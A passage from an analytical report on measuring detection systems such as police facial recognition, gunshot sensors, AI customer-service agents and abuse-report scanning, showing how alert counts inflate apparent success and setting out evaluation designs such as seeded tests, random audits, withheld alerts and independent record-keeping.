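Detecting harmless cancers can raise sensitivity. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen, to 338/431, or 78.4%. That assumption is extreme and probably false, given the aggressive cancers in the AI group. But because sensitivity can rise in this way, its rise is weaker evidence of benefit than a clear fall in interval cancers would have been.

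### Customer-service agents and silent customers

Many companies now let an AI agent answer customers' questions and pass customers to a person only when necessary. Some vendors charge for each conversation the agent resolves. The software company Intercom charged 99 cents per resolution when it launched its agent, Fin, in 2023. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if the customer left without asking for more help. Customers who left may have been satisfied or may have given up.

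An agent can raise this count by answering more questions itself. In an invented example, 1,000 customers write in. A cautious agent answers 500 of them and solves the problem for 450. Of the other 50, 30 ask for a person and 20 leave, so the agent gets credit for 470 resolutions. A bolder agent answers all 1,000 and solves the problem for 550. If the other 450 ask for a person or leave at the same rates, 180 of them leave, and the agent gets credit for 730.

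The bolder agent has solved 100 more problems, but the number of counted resolutions has risen by 260, and the bill has risen from about $465 to $723. The other 160 resolutions were counted because customers gave up. The company could increase the count further by making it harder to reach a person, since more dissatisfied customers would then give up.

Counting only confirmed answers would undercount successes, because satisfied customers often leave without saying that the answer helped. Like the unconfirmed gunshot alerts in New York, these silent departures are not evidence of success or failure. Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to judge whether the conversation solved the problem. That should catch some obvious failures, but the conversation alone doesn't show whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also has a conflict of interest, because it both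 runs the check and bills for the service.

A more useful measure is whether the customer came back about the same problem within, say, two weeks, by chat, phone or email. An agent cannot improve this measure just by answering more questions, and poor answers should make it worse. It misses customers who give up, so the company should also ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved.

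In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are a better measure than silence, but the figure came from the company itself, after one month of use. The following year its chief executive said that cutting costs had gone too far and had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

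Independent research has mostly looked at AI that helps human staff. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and customers were less likely to ask for a manager. The gradual introduction gave the researchers a comparison group, which a vendor's resolution rate lacks. But the workers could ignore a bad suggestion, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work alone.

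### Reports of suspected child abuse material

American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to the police. Platforms find much of the material with software that compares files with known images or estimates whether a new image shows abuse. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

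The total depends heavily on how much the platforms scan. In December 2020, a change in European Union law stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for this material. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Because scanning had stopped, this drop is not evidence that abuse fell. The exemption ended on 3 April 2026, so the same would apply to another fall in European reports.

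The number of reports also depends on how platforms group them. It fell from about 36 million in 2023 to about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let platforms combine reports about the same widely shared image.

A large number of reports may give the police nothing to investigate. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of them, about 5% of all reports NCMEC received that year, came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned data it planned to use to train AI models and reported the possible abuse images it found. According to The Washington Times, NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that law enforcement could not act on any of these reports because they did not include locations or suspects.

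Including Amazon's reports also changes the apparent growth of AI-related abuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a much lower total for the same year. It presumably leaves out Amazon's reports, since the difference is about the size of Amazon's contribution. From 4,700 in 2023, reports rose about 85-fold on the lower count and more than 300-fold on the higher one. Both totals are of reports rather than victims, and many of the reports do not establish what part AI played.

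Amazon said in January 2026 that it deliberately set its scanning to report too much rather than miss anything, and that it removed the suspected material before training its models. That threshold is sensible for cleaning a dataset, where a false alarm removes one harmless image, but much less suitable for police work, where each false alarm can take up an investigator's time. The law adds to the imbalance because platforms can be fined for knowingly failing to report, but can decide most of what a report contains.

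Investigators have made a similar complaint about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Officers from the Internet Crimes Against Children network, which links American police units, testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* reports that, according to the officers, most alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence or had other faults that made them unusable. The officers were testifying for one side, and their experience does not give a precise share of unusable alerts, but their account carries some weight because they have to use the alerts.

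A report can also be hard to use because only software has scanned the file. In 2021 a federal appeals court in the western United States ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that no employee of the platform had viewed. Having a person check each file first would help investigators, but it would limit how many reports a platform could send.

Meta's public figures count the content it acts against, not arrests. Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* (2026) reports that Meta says it took action against 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before any user reported them. Removing such images matters to the people in them, whether or not anyone is arrested.

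As a measure of detection, though, the 97% has the same weakness as New York's gunshot score. Users reported about one million of the 33.2 million pieces before the software found them. If the software had wrongly removed another ten million harmless images, the share found before a user report would have risen to 97.7%. The calculation also leaves out abuse that neither the software nor a user noticed.

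The share of reports that investigators can use is harder to inflate, because sending more poor reports lowers it. A platform could still raise it by reporting only the clearest cases, so evaluators also need a second figure, such as the number of children police identified and protected because of a report. That number also depends on police staffing. It shouldn't be the only measure, because an image can be worth removing even if police cannot identify the child.

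### How independent is the confirming evidence?

| System | What people count | What raises the count | Outcome that more alerts do not raise by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Alerts on patients who meet the definition | Lower threshold, longer time window | Survival among all patients |
| Breast screening | Cancers found | Lower cut-offs, more recalls | Fewer interval cancers, at the same rate of false alarms |
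| Customer service | Conversations without a further request | Answering more questions, making people harder to reach | Problems that stay solved, according to a random sample of customers |
| Abuse reports | Reports sent | More scanning, lower threshold | Share of reports that investigators can use |

Breast screening has the most independent evidence. The software can influence who has a biopsy, but a pathologist decides whether the tissue contains cancer, and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are found without the software. A correct diagnosis still doesn't prove that finding the cancer helped the woman, just as a valid warrant doesn't prove that the police needed a camera to find the man.

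The evidence on abuse reports is also fairly independent, since investigators work for a different organisation and have no reason to favour the platform. But their assessments rarely appear alongside the number of reports, so a platform can announce millions of detections without saying how many of its reports investigators could use.

Sepsis alerts are harder to check because the doctors who receive them also place the orders that help define the disease. To separate the two, evaluators need to know when each alert and order occurred. Hospitals usually have this information, so Kamran and colleagues could re-score the model from existing records.

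Customer service has the weakest evidence of the four. A customer's silence counts as confirmation that the agent succeeded, even though the agent's own behaviour can cause that silence and the vendor may earn money from it.

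## Which measurements cannot be raised by issuing more alerts?

An evaluator can keep extra alerts from raising a measurement by subtracting the successes that the same number of random stops would have produced, or by testing the system on cases whose true answers are known independently of its alerts. With either method, the evaluator usually needs the number of false alerts as well as the detection rate, because a system that alerts on everybody detects every target.

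### Subtracting the background yield

To correct a count of arrests, the evaluator estimates r, the share of random stops that would lead to an arrest, and applies it to the number of alerts:

corrected arrests = arrests − r × alerts.

In the invented example of 100,000 passers-by, r is 3.04%. This is slightly above the 3% yield from people who are not wanted, because random stops would occasionally catch a wanted person.

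| Setting | Alerts | Arrests | Expected from random stops | Corrected arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Middle | 245 | 42 | 7 | 35 |
| Loose | 5,049 | 189 | 153 | 36 |
| Everyone stopped | 100,000 | 3,039 | 3,039 | 0 |

The loose setting looks more than four times as good as the middle one on the raw count. After the correction, the two differ by about one arrest, and stopping everyone scores zero.

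Some algebra shows why the correction works. The corrected count equals

k × (detection rate − share of non-targets who trigger an alert),

where k depends on the crowd and on what officers do at a stop, but not on the threshold. In the example k is 38.5. Adding alerts at random cannot increase the difference. If the system also alerts on a random tenth of the people it has not flagged, the difference shrinks by a tenth. An evaluator who knows the two rates can therefore rank the thresholds without making any random stops.

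The correction does not penalize wasted effort. The loose setting still scores highest, although it needs 4,804 more alerts than the middle one to gain one corrected arrest. The correction also depends on a good estimate of r, especially at loose thresholds. An estimate of 2% would give the loose setting a score of 88 corrected arrests, while an estimate of 4% would give it −13. The strict setting's score would change by less than one arrest in either case.

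Police could not lawfully detain random pedestrians to measure r, but they can estimate parts of it from records. London's watchlists hold about 17,000 images and the city has about nine million residents, so roughly one resident in 500 is on a list, or fewer if some people appear more than once. A random identity check would therefore lead to a watchlist arrest at most about 0.2% of the time. This estimate excludes arrests for drugs, weapons or anything else officers might find during a stop.

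Forces could also pool their records of what happened after mistaken alerts that officers have already acted on. If 100 such stops produced no arrests, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the true arrest rate was below about 3%. London alone has too few mistaken alerts for this. As an upper estimate, the 3.6% arrest rate from searches without suspicion would account for 75 of London's 962 arrests in 2024–25, leaving 887.

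The background yield is easier to measure for gunshot sensors, because officers don't have to stop anyone. A department could send officers to search randomly chosen corners for shell casings. If they found casings in 15 of 500 searches, the background yield would be between about 2% and 5%. New York officers spend 32 minutes on an unconfirmed alert, and at that rate 500 searches would take 267 hours. Officers who know that no alert has come in may search less carefully, but telling them falsely that someone has fired a gun would be dangerous.

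### Planting people whose identity is known

A seeded test can measure both of the rates in the formula above. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how the National Physical Laboratory did this with the volunteers it sent past police cameras in London and Cardiff:

1. Staff photographed the volunteers, logged each walk past the cameras and saved the video.
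2. They later ran the software on the video with a watchlist of the volunteers and about 178,000 police custody photographs. If the software failed to recognise a volunteer, they counted a miss.
3. They ran it again without the volunteers' photographs on the list. Any alert on a volunteer was now false.

The laboratory therefore measured both misses and false alerts from the same 4,000 or so walks. The volunteers were never on the police's live watchlist, so the test did not interrupt the operation. The laboratory ignored alerts on the rest of the crowd, because nobody knew who those people were.

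At a threshold of 0.64, NEC's NeoFace software recognised volunteers on 79% of their walks and made no false matches. At 0.56, it recognised them on 94% but matched the wrong person on 1.15% of walks in the second run. The Metropolitan Police have used 0.64 throughout 2026, and staff did not record 2,861 of this year's alerts as false. If the current software performs as it did in 2022, that would imply that people on the list also walked past unrecognised about 760 times, which cannot be seen from the arrest log.

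Besides its published threshold, NeoFace has settings for which faces are clear enough to compare. At a threshold of 0.60, relaxing these settings raised detection from 85% to 89% and the number of walks with a false match from 10 to 12. A seeded test should therefore record all such settings, because an operator could otherwise loosen the system without changing the threshold.

The software also recognised volunteers less often in heavier crowds. It recognised them on 91% of walks when 70 or fewer people a minute were approaching the camera, and on 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised 77% of volunteers under 170 centimetres and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers.

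The main difficulty is recruiting enough people, because repeated walks by one person are not independent tests. The software may mistake that person for the same stranger each time. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software, the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three people. The laboratory gives the standard error of the 89% detection rate as 0.9 percentage points, nearly twice what 4,000 independent walks would produce.

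The laboratory tested Corsight on the footage it had saved in 2022, which made the results easy to compare with NEC's. At settings with no false alerts, Corsight detected 83% and NEC 79%. At settings where both detected 94%, their false match rates were almost the same. Arrest totals from Essex, which uses Corsight, and London, which uses NEC, would not allow this comparison because the crowds and watchlists differ.

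### Are planted cases too easy?

Wanted people may be harder to recognise than volunteers who were photographed the same day and told to keep their heads up, so critics could reasonably say that a detection rate measured on such volunteers is too high.

A second seeded test suggests that they may be right. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the Corsight system during live Essex Police deployments in 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. In the laboratory, the same product identified 89% at that threshold.

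A gap of 38 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance. Differences in camera positions, photographs, the software's other settings and how each team counted a missed person could all have contributed. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises public services in Essex, suggested that the police bring the two teams together to explain the gap, and recommended regular retesting. There seems to be no published explanation yet.

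Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a summary of the two studies, says that both showed the algorithm performing "at a high level". That is generous, because the system missed about half of the people it was meant to find. The system could still be useful, since officers without cameras would probably recognise far fewer, but a force that relied on the 89% figure would badly underestimate how many people the system misses.

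Evaluators can make planted cases harder. Mansfield notes that the custody collection includes some people photographed on different dates, which would let evaluators test how well the software works despite ageing. The laboratory could also blur its images in a controlled way. Some volunteers could look at their phones or wear caps, and the evaluator could report their results separately.

It would help to test the staff too, because the laboratory's figures leave out the operator who accepts or rejects each match. Airports already test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A police force could put volunteers on a live watchlist without telling the operators which faces were planted. It would have to remove these alerts from its published totals, or the test would inflate them.

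An easy test is less of a problem for comparing two thresholds than for estimating how many wanted people a system misses. The test applies both thresholds to the same cases, so it should usually rank them correctly, though the size of the difference may be wrong. If correct matches score lower on a real street, loosening the threshold there may identify more of the missed people than it did in the test.

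### Checking cases below the threshold

Another way to find misses is to check a random sample of the cases that did not trigger an alert. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and uses the scores to choose many of its audits. If it audited only the returns chosen this way, it would learn nothing about errors in the others. It therefore also audits a random sample, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and update its scoring formula.

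Suppose a tax agency receives a million returns. Its software flags 10,000, and auditors find serious errors in 6,000 of them, a hit rate of 60%. They then audit 1,000 of the other 990,000 at random and find serious errors in 50, or 5%. This implies about 49,500 missed errors, so

detection rate = 6,000 / (6,000 + 49,500) = 11%.

Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 9% and 14%. Neither a count of errors found nor a hit rate would have shown that the software missed so much.

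If the agency flagged another 10,000 returns at random, auditors would find about 500 more errors. The detection rate would rise by only one percentage point, and the hit rate would fall from 60% to about 33%. An evaluator who saw both rates would recognize that the software had not improved.

Random audits take up the time of honest people. In 1995 the Internal Revenue Service shelved a large round of them after complaints in Congress, and the next round covered returns for 2001. The agency designed the new audits so that staff could check some returns without contacting the taxpayer.

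The same design can correct the verification bias in New York's gunshot figures, which arises because nobody searches for shootings where there was no alert. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1983, when researchers described it for medical tests whose results decide who gets a biopsy, as Feng and colleagues note. For gunshot sensors, an outside expert could listen to a random mix of published and dismissed sounds without knowing which were which. The results would still depend on the expert's judgment, so the evaluator should include some recordings of test shots fired at known times.

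A simple random sample works poorly when targets are very rare. At the middle setting in the invented example, the system misses five wanted people among the 99,755 who trigger no alert. A random check of 1,000 would almost certainly find none of them. Checking near misses, the people who score between the middle and loose thresholds, would work better. This group contains four of the five missed people and 4,800 others. A trained examiner could check them all in 80 hours, spending a minute on each pair of photographs.

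This doesn't require stopping anyone, but the police force would have to keep the images long enough to examine them. British police forces normally immediately delete the face data of people who trigger no alert, which is an important protection. A short study with a fixed deletion date would weaken that protection less than routine storage would.

### Withholding some alerts at random

None of the designs so far shows whether an alert changed what happened. Schuler and colleagues describe how a clinical trial could do this by leaving a hospital's alert system active for one group of patients and suppressing it for another. The same idea could work for people wanted by the courts:

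1. The system assigns each person on the watchlist at random to have alerts shown or withheld.
2. When the camera matches someone in the withheld group, the system records the alert but does not show it to the operator.
3. After 30 days, the evaluator checks custody records to see whether each listed person whose face triggered an alert has been arrested on the warrant.

Write Y = 1 if the listed person has been arrested within 30 days and Y = 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of showing an alert is

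average Y in the shown group − average Y in the withheld group.

This estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), a difference nobody can observe for any one person. Multiplying the estimated average by the number of alerts shown gives the estimated number of extra arrests within the month.

Showing more false alerts leaves this total the same, apart from chance variation, and lowers the average effect per alert. If the camera mistakes a stranger for a wanted man, stopping the stranger does not help bring the wanted man into custody. If officers find drugs on the stranger and arrest him, that arrest does not count, because the evaluator decided in advance to count only wanted people taken into custody.

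The number of alerts needed depends on how many people the police would have arrested anyway. On the 16 deployments that Essex Police list on their website, 145 alerts led to 44 arrests, or 30%. Suppose that 30% of people in the shown group are in custody within a month, and that 20% of those in the withheld group are too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

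7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290 people.

The total is 580. At nine alerts per deployment, Essex would need about 64 deployments. The Metropolitan Police, with about 300 alerts a month, would need about two months, or somewhat longer because some people trigger more than one alert.

Withholding alerts can endanger people, and for some alerts the danger rules out this design. No police force should let a suspected murderer walk past to collect better data, and no hospital should suppress a warning it already knows saves lives. But there are several ways to reduce the danger.

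A police force could withhold one in ten alerts instead of half. It would then withhold alerts for only 144 people instead of 290, but it would need about 1,440 people in total, which would take London about five months. The force could also exclude anyone wanted for violence and anyone missing or at risk, although the result would then apply only to the remaining people.

The safest time to withhold alerts is when a force is considering a looser threshold. The force can randomly withhold some of the alerts that the change would add. Officers would not have seen these under the old threshold, so people are no less safe than before. This also measures whether the added alerts do any good, which is what the force needs to know.

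When a system issues more alerts than staff can handle, withholding some need not reduce the number they act on. Oakland's plate readers issue about 3,000 alerts a day, and officers already ignore many of them. Choosing at random which of several equally serious alerts to withhold would sacrifice little and would create a comparison group.

Effects on rare outcomes are harder to detect. Suppose a hospital's alerts fire for 10% of patients, and showing them cuts deaths in this group from 10% to 9%. A trial that randomly withholds some of these alerts would need about 27,000 patients whose alerts fire, from 270,000 hospital stays, to detect the difference. Randomising all patients and comparing their overall death rates, 2.0% and 1.9%, would require about 600,000 stays. The first trial needs fewer because it compares only patients whom the alerts could have affected, but few hospitals could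 run even that trial alone. Most would have to pool their records or choose a more common outcome, such as time to antibiotics, which is weaker evidence of benefit.

Schuler and colleagues also warn about systems that make repeated predictions, because an alert can change a patient's treatment and therefore all the later predictions. A hospital should randomize each patient once per stay instead of once per alert.

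A trial like this measures both how accurate the alerts are and what staff do with them. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A finding of no benefit there would not prove that the recommendations were bad, but the agency could correctly conclude that it was getting little for its money.

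### Randomising places and days

If withholding individual alerts would be wrong, the evaluator can randomise where or when the whole system runs, as researchers did with plate readers in Arizona and Virginia. Since a police force never has enough cameras for every street, it could list the places where it would use them, pair those with similar crime, and toss a coin to decide which place in each pair gets cameras. The estimated effect is the average difference in outcomes between the places with cameras and their partners.

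The precision of the result depends on the number of neighbourhoods, not the number of people who walk through them. Suppose each neighbourhood has about 200 recorded crimes in six months, and the difference between the two neighbourhoods in a pair typically varies by about 30 crimes for reasons unrelated to cameras. Detecting a 10% fall in recorded crime would take about 20 pairs, and detecting a 5% fall would take more than 70.

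The Metropolitan Police's Croydon pilot covered one hand-picked neighbourhood and had no comparison area. The force could have listed a dozen crime hotspots and randomly chosen one to get the cameras. The cameras would still have gone to a place that needed them, and the other hotspots would have provided a fair comparison.

In January 2026 the home secretary announced that the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales would rise fivefold to 50, according to Wilding and Booth. If the vans arrive in batches, the government could draw lots for the order in which forces receive them and use the forces still waiting as a comparison group, without denying any force its van.

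The design can fail if the effects spread from one place in a pair to the other. Thieves may move to the street without cameras, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are. Officers may also arrest a prolific burglar who worked in both neighbourhoods, which would hide some of the benefit. Leaving a gap between the places in a pair reduces both errors.

Simply comparing days with and without a deployment gives much weaker evidence, because police choose the days. Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology, says the Cambridge study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after the Essex deployments. But a van that visits a town for a day could hardly change the town's crime figures much, even if every arrest were worthwhile.

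### Outcomes recorded without the system

Randomisation does not help much if the outcome depends on the alerts. If the evaluator counted all arrests in each neighbourhood, the one with cameras could score better because officers there made more mistaken stops. The outcome should come from records that somebody would have kept in the same way without the system. The MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

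Issuing more alerts does not raise the crime count in a victim survey, because interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. Police officers also cannot downgrade the answers. Surveys miss murders, drug dealing and shoplifting, and people's memories are imperfect, but these errors should be similar in places with and without cameras.

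Victim surveys need large samples. Suppose 5% of residents are victims of theft each year and the cameras cut this to 4.5%. An evaluator would have to interview about 28,000 people in each group of neighbourhoods to detect the difference. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews roughly that many people nationwide each year. Victim surveys are therefore better for checking a national programme than for checking one town's cameras.

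Hospital records are more practical for gunshot sensors. If hospitals treated 60 people shot outdoors in the covered area, and the system issued an alert at the right time and place for 48 of them, its detection rate for shootings with a victim would be 80%, give or take ten percentage points. Police would not need to find casings. A system that issues very many alerts could match some shootings by coincidence, so the evaluator should also count how many alerts match the same places at randomly chosen times.

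Court records could show how long police take to arrest each wanted person on the list, including those who never pass a camera. Comparing these times between forces that have received a camera van and those still waiting for one would show whether the cameras bring people to court sooner or mainly change which officers arrest them.

### Publishing results at several thresholds

A single detection rate does not show whether a slightly stricter threshold would have done almost as well. The National Physical Laboratory published Corsight's results at five thresholds, so readers can calculate what each step adds. The table applies those results to 100 days like the one in the invented example, with a total of 5,000 passes by wanted people and a watchlist of 18,000 images. It also uses the example's arrest rates of 80% for correct alerts and 3% for mistaken ones.

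| Change in threshold | Wanted people added | False alerts added | Marginal yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 60 | 180 | 500 | 23% |
| 60 to 55 | 130 | 1,200 | 11% |
| 55 to 50 | 120 | 3,500 | 6% |
| 50 to 45 | 105 | 6,800 | 4% |

Each step finds slightly fewer wanted people than the one before and adds at least about twice as many false alerts. By the last step, the marginal yield is close to the 3% background yield, although the detection rate is still rising. The first row is the least certain because it rests on only two false alerts in the test.

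Essex Police used the laboratory's results to choose their threshold. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering it from 55 to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% but also increase the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The force stayed at 55. The Cambridge study had suggested a lower threshold because it found that the system recognised people from some ethnic groups better than others.

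Taylor's two percentages are hard to compare because the 1.7% is a share of wanted people and the 0.23% is a share of everyone else. The 0.23% also appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images, about 80 times the size of a typical Essex watchlist. Essex Police list 16 deployments, in which the cameras scanned about 281,000 faces. Scaled to those deployments, the laboratory's results imply about three more correct alerts and eight more false ones.

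Even this estimate may overstate the false alerts. The same scaling predicts about six at the existing threshold, but Essex recorded none on those deployments. One entry does list an incorrect intervention. The laboratory's volunteers included many more Black and Asian people than a typical Essex crowd, and all seven of its false alerts at a threshold of 55 involved Black or Asian volunteers. Essex could test a threshold of 51 by having operators examine the extra matches without sending anyone to stop the people flagged.

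Published results should also state the size of the watchlist. Essex Police equate a false alert likelihood of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but one in 57,000 is about 0.002%. The higher figure fits the laboratory's test with a watchlist of 180,000 images, and the lower figure fits its estimate for a watchlist of 1,800.

### Matching the design to the inflation

| Design | Inflation it stops | Figure to report beside it |
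|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the background yield | Arrests that random stops would also have produced | Number of alerts |
| Seeded test | Treating an alert as proof that it was correct | False alerts at the same settings and watchlist size |
| Random checks below the threshold | Leaving out misses that nobody looked for | Hit rate above the threshold |
| Withheld alerts | Credit for outcomes that would have happened anyway | Number of alerts withheld and who was excluded |
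| Randomised places or days | Credit for choosing busy sites or for a general fall in crime | Number of places |
| Outcomes recorded without the system | Successes that exist only because staff acted on alerts | Margin of error |
| Results at several thresholds | A good average that hides poor added alerts | Marginal yield of each step |

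## Who should set the threshold, judge the alerts and keep the records?

All of these designs depend on people who may have a stake in the result. If one police unit sets the threshold, decides which alerts were correct and writes the public log, it can, without falsifying anything, choose the settings and definitions that make the system look best. England and Wales have spent more than a decade dealing with a similar problem in crime recording.

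### Judging the records again

In 2014, inspectors checked how well all 43 police forces in England and Wales recorded the crimes that people reported to them. HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), the report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, describes the method:

1. The inspectors drew a random sample of incidents from the 12 months to October 2013, before they announced the inspection, so forces could not have changed their behaviour because of it.
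2. They chose incidents by what the call handler first wrote down. If a force opened a call as a burglary and later closed it as a suspicious incident, it could still be in the sample.
3. They took extra robberies and sexual offences, which are rare, and adjusted for this in the national figures.
4. Auditors listened to the original calls and decided, under national rules, whether the force should have recorded a crime.
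5. An expert from outside the team reviewed the results, and forces could challenge them.

Forces had failed to record 19% of the 6,880 reported crimes in the sample, which implied more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The share was higher for violent crimes (33%) and sexual offences (26%). The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 involving rape.

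By contrast, 96% of the crime records had the right heading, so an auditor who reread only the existing records would have missed most of the problem. HMIC looked for deliberate manipulation but found little firm evidence of it, and mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Records can therefore be badly wrong even when few people are falsifying them.

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS because it also covers fire services, has repeated the exercise. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives these estimates of the share of reported crimes that forces recorded:

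| Inspections | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the recording rules changed in May 2023. If a victim reports stalking and criminal damage by the same person, for example, police now have to record only the stalking, which leaves fewer crimes for them to miss. HMICFRS still attributes the higher figures largely to better recording. Judging one sample under both the old and the new rules would show how much the rule change and better recording each contributed.

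The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of British official statistics, calls regular outside audits a key driver of the improvement, and the nine forces it interviewed agreed. The forces had some reason to speak well of their inspectors, but some places made large gains, with Kent and Cleveland each rising from under 84% to over 96% between two inspections.

Better recording can make a police force look worse, as it did in Chicago when recorded larcenies tripled. A force that starts counting its false alerts properly could look worse for the same reason, which is a good reason to have someone else count them.

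### Assessors who do not know about the alert

HMIC's description of its method does not mention hiding each force's decision from the auditors. Hiding the decision matters more with alerts, because an alert already suggests the answer. An evaluator could adapt the method for gunshot sensors as follows:

1. Before the trial, write down what counts as gunfire, what counts as evidence and how long to wait for evidence to emerge.
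2. Draw random samples of the sounds that led to alerts and the sounds that the company dismissed.
3. Remove anything that reveals which is which, including phrases such as "responded to an alert" in officers' reports.
4. Shuffle the cases and have two assessors judge each one separately as gunfire, not gunfire or impossible to tell.
5. Have a third assessor settle disagreements, and publish how often the first two disagreed.

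Suppose that in one month the company sends 1,000 alerts and dismisses 4,000 other sounds, and that the assessors hear 200 of each.

| Sample | Gunfire | Not gunfire | Impossible to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 alerts | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| 200 dismissed sounds | 4 | 186 | 10 |

Each sampled alert represents five alerts, and each sampled dismissal represents 20. The month's alerts therefore include about 350 real shootings and 200 unconfirmed cases, so the hit rate is between 35% and 55%. The dismissed sounds include about 80 real shootings and another 200 unconfirmed cases. The police learned of between 56% and 87% of the shootings that the sensors picked up.

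These wide ranges are more informative than a single precise figure that depends on how someone chose to count the unconfirmed cases. Sampling error widens them further. Four shootings in a sample of 200 dismissed sounds could mean anywhere from about 20 to 200 in the whole month, so the evaluator should probably sample more of the dismissals. The method also does not count shootings that the sensors never picked up.

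Blinding is harder for facial recognition, because assessors will see a resemblance in nearly every pair of photographs, whether or not the pair set off an alert. The evaluator can mix in pairs already known to show the same person or different people, such as two photographs of one person taken years apart, or photographs of two people who look very alike. If assessors often accept the lookalikes as matches, their verdicts on the real alerts deserve less trust.

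In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) used some of these precautions to test several AI systems that describe police body-camera footage. They ran the systems on 27 British recordings, and an automated judge decided whether each event a system listed could be seen or heard in the footage. They checked the judge against human labels made blind. They also reported the rate of unsupported events separately, which was 13.6% for the system that did best overall.

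Their list of correct answers was less independent, because two people made it by correcting event lists that other AI models had drafted. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that this can anchor the correctors to the drafts and leave out events the models did not propose. Assessors should therefore record their own judgement before they see any system's output.

### Fixing the settings in advance

The Manchester deployment had a hit rate of 7%, 87% or 100%, depending on how success was defined, so an evaluator should define success before seeing the results. A written plan should also fix the threshold, the software version, the rules for who goes on the watchlist and the length of the trial.

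Srivastava and Sah add that an organisation should decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be before it acts, with a higher standard where mistakes could endanger people. They also want an outsider to be able to retrace the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. For example, a police force might commit to keeping a looser threshold only if at least one in ten of the added alerts leads to the arrest of a wanted person. It could overrule that commitment later, but would have to do so openly.

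Some changes during a trial are unavoidable because software needs updates and cameras break. A log should record each change's date, old and new settings, reason, expected effect and approver. For example, an entry might record that a force lowered its threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 because detectives wanted more leads, and that it expected 90 more alerts a month. Two months later, someone might add that the change produced 180 more alerts and nine arrests of wanted people, a marginal yield of 5%. Under the commitment above, the force would then restore the old threshold. If police chiefs had kept an entry like this when they reversed the stricter threshold on the national face-matching system, they would have had to find out how many of the regained leads were correct.

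The person who approves a change should not benefit from a higher count. A suitable model is the *force crime registrar*, an official who oversees how a British police force records crime. In 2014, HMIC recommended that registrars report directly to the deputy chief constable and have access to the chief constable. It also recommended that only people independent of an investigation be able to cancel a crime record, and that only the registrar be able to do so in rape cases. HMICFRS says that all the 2014 recommendations have since taken effect. One force told the Office for Statistics Regulation that it has a "sterile corridor" between its recording and performance teams.

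The officers who run the cameras could propose an alert threshold, and a registrar could approve it. Outside assessors would judge the sample, and the software would write the log. In an emergency, such as a search for an armed suspect, officers may not have time to ask for approval, so the rules could let them loosen the threshold for 24 hours. It would then return to the approved setting unless the registrar agreed to an extension.

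A registrar still works for the chief constable, whose reputation depends on the figures. Having one is safer than letting the camera team approve its own settings, but it doesn't replace outside inspection. The post also needs to last, unlike the independent review unit that Washington closed around 2013.

### A contract score with two penalties

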